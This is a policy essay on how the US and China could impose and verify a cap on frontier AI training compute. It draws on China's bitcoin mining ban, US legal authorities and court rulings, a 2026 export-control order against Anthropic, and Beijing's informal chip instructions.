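In the United States, missing information is a bigger problem than false information. Large companies have lawyers who check what they tell the government. Those lawyers also resist sharing trade secrets, which may be why the four largest American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much compute they provide to Chinese customers.

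Washington also has few people to check the answers it gets. In 2024, BIS had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. The annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center would buy about 250 GB300s. A bigger team could audit five large chip owners, but neither agency has one for this purpose.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's attempt to eliminate cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is a rare test of whether Beijing can find computing that people want to hide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates each country's share of mining from location data provided by mining pools, groups of miners who work together and split their earnings.

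| Period | China's measured share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, from a different source | 12.2% |

Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling sharply even before the June 2021 crackdown. Many miners then left China. From the end of April to the end of August, Rauchs reported, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%.

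The fall to zero was probably partly an error. Miners could hardly have found or built enough secret sites to regain 22% of the world total in one month. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance think many miners stayed in China and hid their locations just after the ban, then became less careful. If so, some of the mining recorded in other countries that summer was probably in China.

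The authorities found many miners when they looked. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that Jiangsu province traced about 4,500 internet addresses to illegal mining, and that about a fifth belonged to public institutions. Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts dozens of state-owned entities for mining crypto* reports that neighboring Zhejiang found 4,699 addresses linked to mining, 183 of them at 78 state-owned entities. China's top planning agency also told local officials to investigate abnormal power use.

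But mining survived in China, which *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) still ranks third in the world, at about 115 exahashes per second. An exahash is 10^18 attempts at the puzzle. Philpot's estimate isn't directly comparable with Cambridge's because it also uses machine sales and data on the software miners install.

More than five years after the ban, China's miners would be using about 2.3 gigawatts, assuming 20 joules per trillion attempts, a typical figure for fairly recent machines. That is ten times the power needed for the 10^27 example. Enforcement in Xinjiang has continued to reduce the total, so Beijing hasn't given up enforcing the ban.

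### The American survey of miners

Washington tried to measure only cryptocurrency mining, and the attempt lasted 37 days. On January 24, 2024, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked the White House budget office to approve an emergency survey of miners' electricity use. The office agreed within days, and the EIA told miners to respond by February 23. The survey covered 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024).

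Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22. They argued that there was no real emergency and that the EIA had skipped the public comment period that federal law normally requires. The EIA had justified its haste with a rising bitcoin price, which might encourage more mining, and a cold snap that had increased demand for electricity. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to shut down in cold weather.

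The plaintiffs also objected to revealing proprietary information. They argued that disclosure would cause them irreparable harm, according to Earthjustice's *Texas bitcoin miners don’t have to report energy usage yet*. The trade group's president complained that the government had promised to publish "sensitive business information", in a statement published by Disruption Banking as *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024).

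A judge temporarily blocked the survey the day after the plaintiffs sued, and the budget office withdrew it three days later. In the March 1 settlement, described in Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to use the ordinary comment process for any similar survey.

The case ended before a court decided whether the EIA could require this information through the normal process. The EIA's proposed data center survey uses that process, which is slower. Section 705 would give BIS a stronger legal basis for asking an urgent question about training runs, but BIS would still have to expect a lawsuit.

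### How far a frontier cluster resembles a mine

A cryptocurrency mine and a frontier AI cluster can both consist of thousands of machines that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, in a plain building near cheap electricity. Some mines are becoming AI data centers. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. Some miners have also used graphics cards, which are related to today's AI chips. The Block's *China Supreme Court sides with Genesis Mining* describes a dispute over 485,000 of these cards.

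A frontier cluster should nevertheless be easier to find. Mining machines barely need to communicate, so miners can scatter them across many small sites. Miners can also switch the machines off quickly when power is scarce. Frontier developers prefer to put their chips in one place with fast connections, and they need highly skilled staff. Buying 116,000 GB300s would also leave a much larger trail of payments than equipping a small mine.

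Looking for one large site could become less useful. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could train large models across many separate sites, and proposes that governments register clusters above a threshold for either computing throughput or chip memory.

It would be harder to discover what a frontier cluster was doing than to detect Bitcoin mining. Training a forbidden model can look much like permitted work, and a large AI company has legitimate reasons to own the chips. Researchers can also estimate roughly how much Bitcoin mining is happening worldwide from the network itself, so they only have to work out where it is. AI training has no equivalent public total that a government could compare with its records to find out whether it had missed a run.

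## Declaring a cap and making it stick

If both governments decided to ban training runs above 10^27 operations, Beijing could notify its six or so leading developers within days. Washington could notify American developers just as fast, but no existing law clearly lets the president limit how much compute a company uses inside the United States. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who gives the order | Time to take effect | Maximum penalty | Court challenge | How it could end |
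|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: export-control letter | Commerce Department | Hours | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Limited, because Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary suits against agencies | Another letter |
| US: order under the DPA | President, or an agency the president chooses | Days or weeks | One year in prison and $10,000 | Very likely | Court ruling, new president or the DPA's expiry |
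| US: emergency order | President | Days | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Very likely | Court ruling or new president |
| US: act of Congress | Congress and the president | Months or years | Whatever Congress chooses | Mainly on constitutional grounds | Repeal, or a president who doesn't enforce it |
| China: informal instruction | CAC, NDRC or MIIT | Days | Nothing published, but a company could lose permits, power or chips | None in practice | Quietly, at any time |
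| China: published rule | One or more ministries | Days to months | Modest fines, or suspension of a service | A company can contest a penalty but not the rule | Replacement or neglect |

### Stretching existing laws

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, lists the DPA and the export rules among the most promising powers the government already has. But it concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

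The part of the DPA that lets BIS demand information doesn't let it forbid anything. To impose a cap, the president would need Title I, which covers priority for government orders and the allocation of scarce materials. The best precedent is from the Korean War, when the government rationed steel, copper and aluminum among civilian users, but it did so because weapons factories needed the metal. To control a civilian market today, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military can't get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips might pass the first test, but the second is harder because a limit on the size of training runs would leave just as many chips in civilian hands.

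The House bill to renew the DPA would also restrict these powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who wanted a cap could meet that condition by declaring an emergency.

The DPA also allows a voluntary cap, though any developer could refuse to join. If the five leading developers agreed among themselves to train smaller models, they might break antitrust law. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement the government has approved for national defense.

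The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents block transactions during emergencies, is a worse fit. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve some foreign interest. An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas has little connection to a foreign threat or a foreign interest. An article in the legal publication Lawfare considers whether the president could make model vetting mandatory and dismisses IEEPA fairly quickly.

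Export controls apply even inside the United States, where the government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. BIS could therefore require a license before foreign employees handled the weights of any model trained with more than 10^27 operations. This would make a large run awkward because developers employ many foreign researchers, but a company could still do the run with an all-American team. BIS could also refuse licenses for chips at a developer's overseas sites until the developer accepted the cap. This might work, but it would help the developer argue in court that BIS was using export law to regulate something other than exports.

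### What the courts might say

In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and six justices held that this doesn't include taxing them. Hunton's *Special Analysis*, by a law firm, describes how the justices divided:

- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress for actions of vast economic and political significance.
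- Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the doctrine but reached the same result by reading the law in the ordinary way.
- Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would have upheld the tariffs, and said the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs.

A cap under an old law would probably struggle with the first six. Roberts's group asked whether the power was extraordinary and whether any earlier president had claimed it. No president has used the DPA or IEEPA to limit the size of a computation. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency laws, warning that "emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies".

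The three dissenters might be friendlier to a cap that was part of a deal with China, but their votes alone wouldn't be enough to uphold it. Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarizes an essay by the Harvard law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who thinks the opinions leave unsettled whether or how the Court will apply the doctrine in such cases. A deal also wouldn't automatically bind American companies. The Court held in 2008 that if a treaty needs legislation to take effect at home, the president can't put it into effect alone.

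It is hard to predict how long an unlawful cap would last. The broadest tariffs stayed in force for more than ten months before the Supreme Court ruled, but a judge blocked the EIA's survey of cryptocurrency miners a day after the miners sued. A president who wanted only a short pause might get one from an order that courts eventually struck down.

The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to a cap on compute than to most AI rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment doesn't cover hardware and probably doesn't protect model weights, though it probably does protect algorithms. They draw on a 1990s case about encryption software in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only a machine reads. That decision isn't binding, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status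 of weights unclear. A limit on operations has the advantage of applying regardless of the model's purpose or output.

Restricting research, which Barnett thinks a lasting cap might require, would be much riskier. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Publishing weights may also be hard to restrict. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left Washington little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts could therefore uphold an American cap but strike down the measures needed to keep it useful.

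### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Washington has used export controls once to shut down frontier AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

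Officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They were worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reportedly demonstrated. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, saying the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

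Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for something, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad.

The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable also never receives its weights or code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability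 by training on its answers. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the order was no longer in effect a week later.

On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards in the meantime.

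The speed is impressive, but it would be hard to repeat with a training run. Anyone with an account could check that Fable was off. If Commerce ordered a developer to stop a run in Texas, the data center would look the same from outside, so officials would need logs, power readings or a visit to confirm it had ended. The license requirement also covered access to finished models and didn't forbid Anthropic from training new ones.

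The episode also shows how much discretion officials had. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Other developers deferred to the government anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26 and waited until July for permission to release it widely. A compute cap would at least give developers a number to stay below.

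The order is a poor precedent for durability because it lasted 18 days, slightly less time than Colossus 2 would need for one run of 10^27 operations.

### The superintelligence ban bill

An act of Congress would remove most doubts about legal authority. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that without one, courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system for models.

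The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements with the same aim. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

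Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One test is whether it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Another is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some people would say that today's best models already pass the first test. A limit on operations is easier to check before training, so the regulator could use one to decide which projects count as "advanced" during the pause.

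The bill has little chance of passing soon. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill had, but noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, already shared an opposition to data centers. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

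Sanders has also proposed limiting the hardware. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would slow the growth of America's chip stock, and compliance would be easy to check from the air. But it wouldn't limit training at existing sites such as Colossus 2.

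Even a law that survives in court can fail if the president doesn't enforce it. Congress voted in April 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a First Amendment challenge in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and kept extending that instruction for about a year until a deal closed. Congress could make it harder for a president to suspend a cap this way by letting states or private parties sue over violations.

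### How Beijing gives orders

China has no published law that limits training compute either. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveys 40 legal instruments for powers to halt AI. It finds that China's 2023 generative AI rules require companies to stop producing illegal content, remove it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. This requirement concerns a model's output rather than the amount of compute used to train it.

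The lack of a specific law would hardly delay Beijing. On August 30, 2021, regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week, and the rule took effect two days later. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Like that rule, a compute cap would need a numerical limit, a short deadline and a few large companies to carry it out.

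But Tencent reported that figure itself, and children can borrow an adult's account. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues checked an earlier limit, from 2019, against playing data from a company that supplies software to game developers. They found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen. They couldn't tell children from adults in the data, so the limit may have worked better than the result suggests. Still, a fast order with good official numbers may have done very little.

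Beijing can also punish quickly. In July 2021, the CAC opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi sold shares in New York, and had Didi's app removed from stores two days later. A year later it fined the company 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the estimated cost of the run in the 10^27 example.

### The instructions on Nvidia chips

Beijing's orders about buying Nvidia chips are its closest equivalent to a compute cap, because they went to the companies and concerned the hardware that a cap would cover. Beijing published hardly any of them, so most of the details come from journalists' unnamed sources.

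| Date | Reported instruction |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Officials question large companies about buying Nvidia's H20 and urge them to avoid it |
| September 2025 | The CAC tells companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for China |
| November 2025 | State-funded data centers that are less than 30% complete must remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them |
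| Mid-January 2026 | Customs officials block Nvidia's H200, and companies hear that they should buy it only when necessary |
| Late January 2026 | Beijing approves the first several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for large internet companies |

Companies seem to have obeyed the instructions on direct purchases. According to the Financial Times, some had planned to order tens of thousands of the RTX Pro 6000D and told their suppliers to stop work after hearing from the CAC. Nvidia's sales of H20s fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending that October. Washington had banned the sales for part of that period, so Beijing's instructions don't explain the whole drop. But the ban was over by October, and Nvidia's finance chief said large orders hadn't come because of geopolitics and Chinese competition.

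Obedience was fairly easy to check in this case, because the chips had to pass through customs and Nvidia published its sales. In September 2025, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's chips, and two months later the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were training more models abroad to use them. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents rented overseas suggests how much compute the instructions didn't affect.

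Developers would probably respond to a cap in the same way. They would stop the runs officials could easily see, and some would look for capacity in Malaysia or for unrecorded chips. Beijing would have to say explicitly that the cap applied to Chinese companies' runs anywhere in the world.

### Exempting national champions

The reversal in January 2026 is also the best recent evidence on exemptions. Beijing went from blocking H200s to approving them in about two weeks. The first approvals reportedly went to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and Reuters put their total at more than 400,000 chips. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that is more than enough for the example run. But Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales, so the approvals may have meant less than they seemed to.

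The pressure for exemptions would be strongest when a cap began to constrain developers. The first company to reach the limit would probably be China's best developer, and officials who want to catch up with the United States would have to hold it back. They could instead exempt it with a phone call or label its training run a state research project.

Beijing has been willing to hurt its leading companies before. In November 2020, it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock market debut in history. Five months later, it fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan. But the leadership saw those companies as a threat to its control. It would probably enforce a cap just as strictly if it feared AI in the same way, and much less strictly if it had agreed to the cap mainly to slow the Americans.

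Washington has favorites too. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. The Pentagon would almost certainly ask for an exemption for its own projects. American developers could at least take a rival's special treatment to court or to the press, and with billions of dollars at stake, they would have a strong incentive to do so.

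### Will developers expect it to last?

Large data centers take about two years to build, so developers care more about whether a cap will still apply when their next site opens than about whether it is legal today. American developers have good reasons to doubt that it will. Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A cap imposed by executive order in early 2027 could disappear when a new president takes office in January 2029, so a developer might obey it while continuing to build for the day it ends.

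Chinese developers don't have to think about elections, but they have seen many enforcement campaigns fade. Cryptocurrency mining survived the 2021 ban. The crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021 gave way to official encouragement by 2023. A Chinese developer also can't look up whether an informal instruction is still in force, so it may keep obeying out of caution long after officials have lost interest, or start testing the limit while officials still care about it.

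Penalties matter less than the chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine would add about 0.1% to the cost of a $1.1 billion run. Executives would be more afraid of going to prison or losing access to chips, which either government could cut off.

Both governments would also need staff to enforce the rule. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut a third of the workforce at the federal cybersecurity agency, one of three agencies responsible for the new testing process, and that a federal judge called the Pentagon's action against Anthropic an unconstitutional abuse of power. A developer that disliked a cap might reasonably expect weak monitoring and a decent chance of winning in court.

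### Will the rival believe it?

Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage. So Beijing would want to know whether it would find out if an American company cheated, and Washington would want to know the same about China.

Many people think American promises are easier to check because so many Americans can expose a broken one. In June, Anthropic announced the Commerce Department's order the same evening. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the first lawsuit came a week after that. Chinese officials could follow all of this. By contrast, outsiders know about Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips mainly because anonymous sources told reporters. Beijing would hear the same day if Washington repealed a cap, and could then lift its own,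 but Washington might not learn for months that Beijing had quietly exempted Alibaba. On this view, how much Beijing knows about its own compute hardly matters, because it can't reassure anyone without sharing what it knows.

This openness does not extend to all rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the unpublished voluntary framework.

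American openness reveals a lot about laws and disputes but very little about the details of training runs, such as whether Mythos 5 exceeded 10^27 operations. Beijing would also worry about a classified project at a national laboratory, where employees could go to prison for talking and there would be no investors to inform. Beijing would expect Washington to hide its most important work, so a free press would do little to reassure it.

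China's promise may even be easier to check, because China has less compute. A secret run would take up a much larger share of its chips, and satellites can watch the few Chinese sites large enough to come close to supporting one. American intelligence agencies could therefore gain some confidence in a Chinese promise without Beijing's help, while Chinese agencies would have to search a much larger industry to check an American one.

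This reply is convincing for now, at least for large runs inside China. It will weaken as China's stock grows, and it already has gaps for smuggled chips, rented capacity and 8-bit training. Satellites also can't show whether officials have quietly granted an exemption. American openness is most useful for detecting exemptions, since they tend to anger competitors.

Beijing might also doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. In 2018, Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which was unusually easy to verify, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, with a matching law, would be harder to abandon, but neither looks likely soon.

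Beijing could share some of its private knowledge by giving Washington a list of its large sites and letting inspectors count the chips at Horinger. But an honest inventory would include smuggled chips, so Washington would probably have to promise not to use it to prosecute the smugglers or punish the buyers. Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can. This would help most where neither side could prove what had happened inside a building.

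### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments have started talking about AI, but not publicly about compute. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Such an agreement would go further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision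 to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has announced a limit on training runs, clusters or chips. They also haven't announced any exchange of compute data, any inspections, or what would happen if one side thought the other was cheating. Human control over weapons is an easier subject because it doesn't require either country to slow down or open its data centers.

The incident channel may be the most useful result for a future cap. If American analysts saw an unexplained new cluster in Inner Mongolia, or Chinese analysts suspected a secret run in Texas, they could ask about it through the channel. The answer would still need checking, but a government that gave false answers would risk its rival finding out later from satellites or informants.
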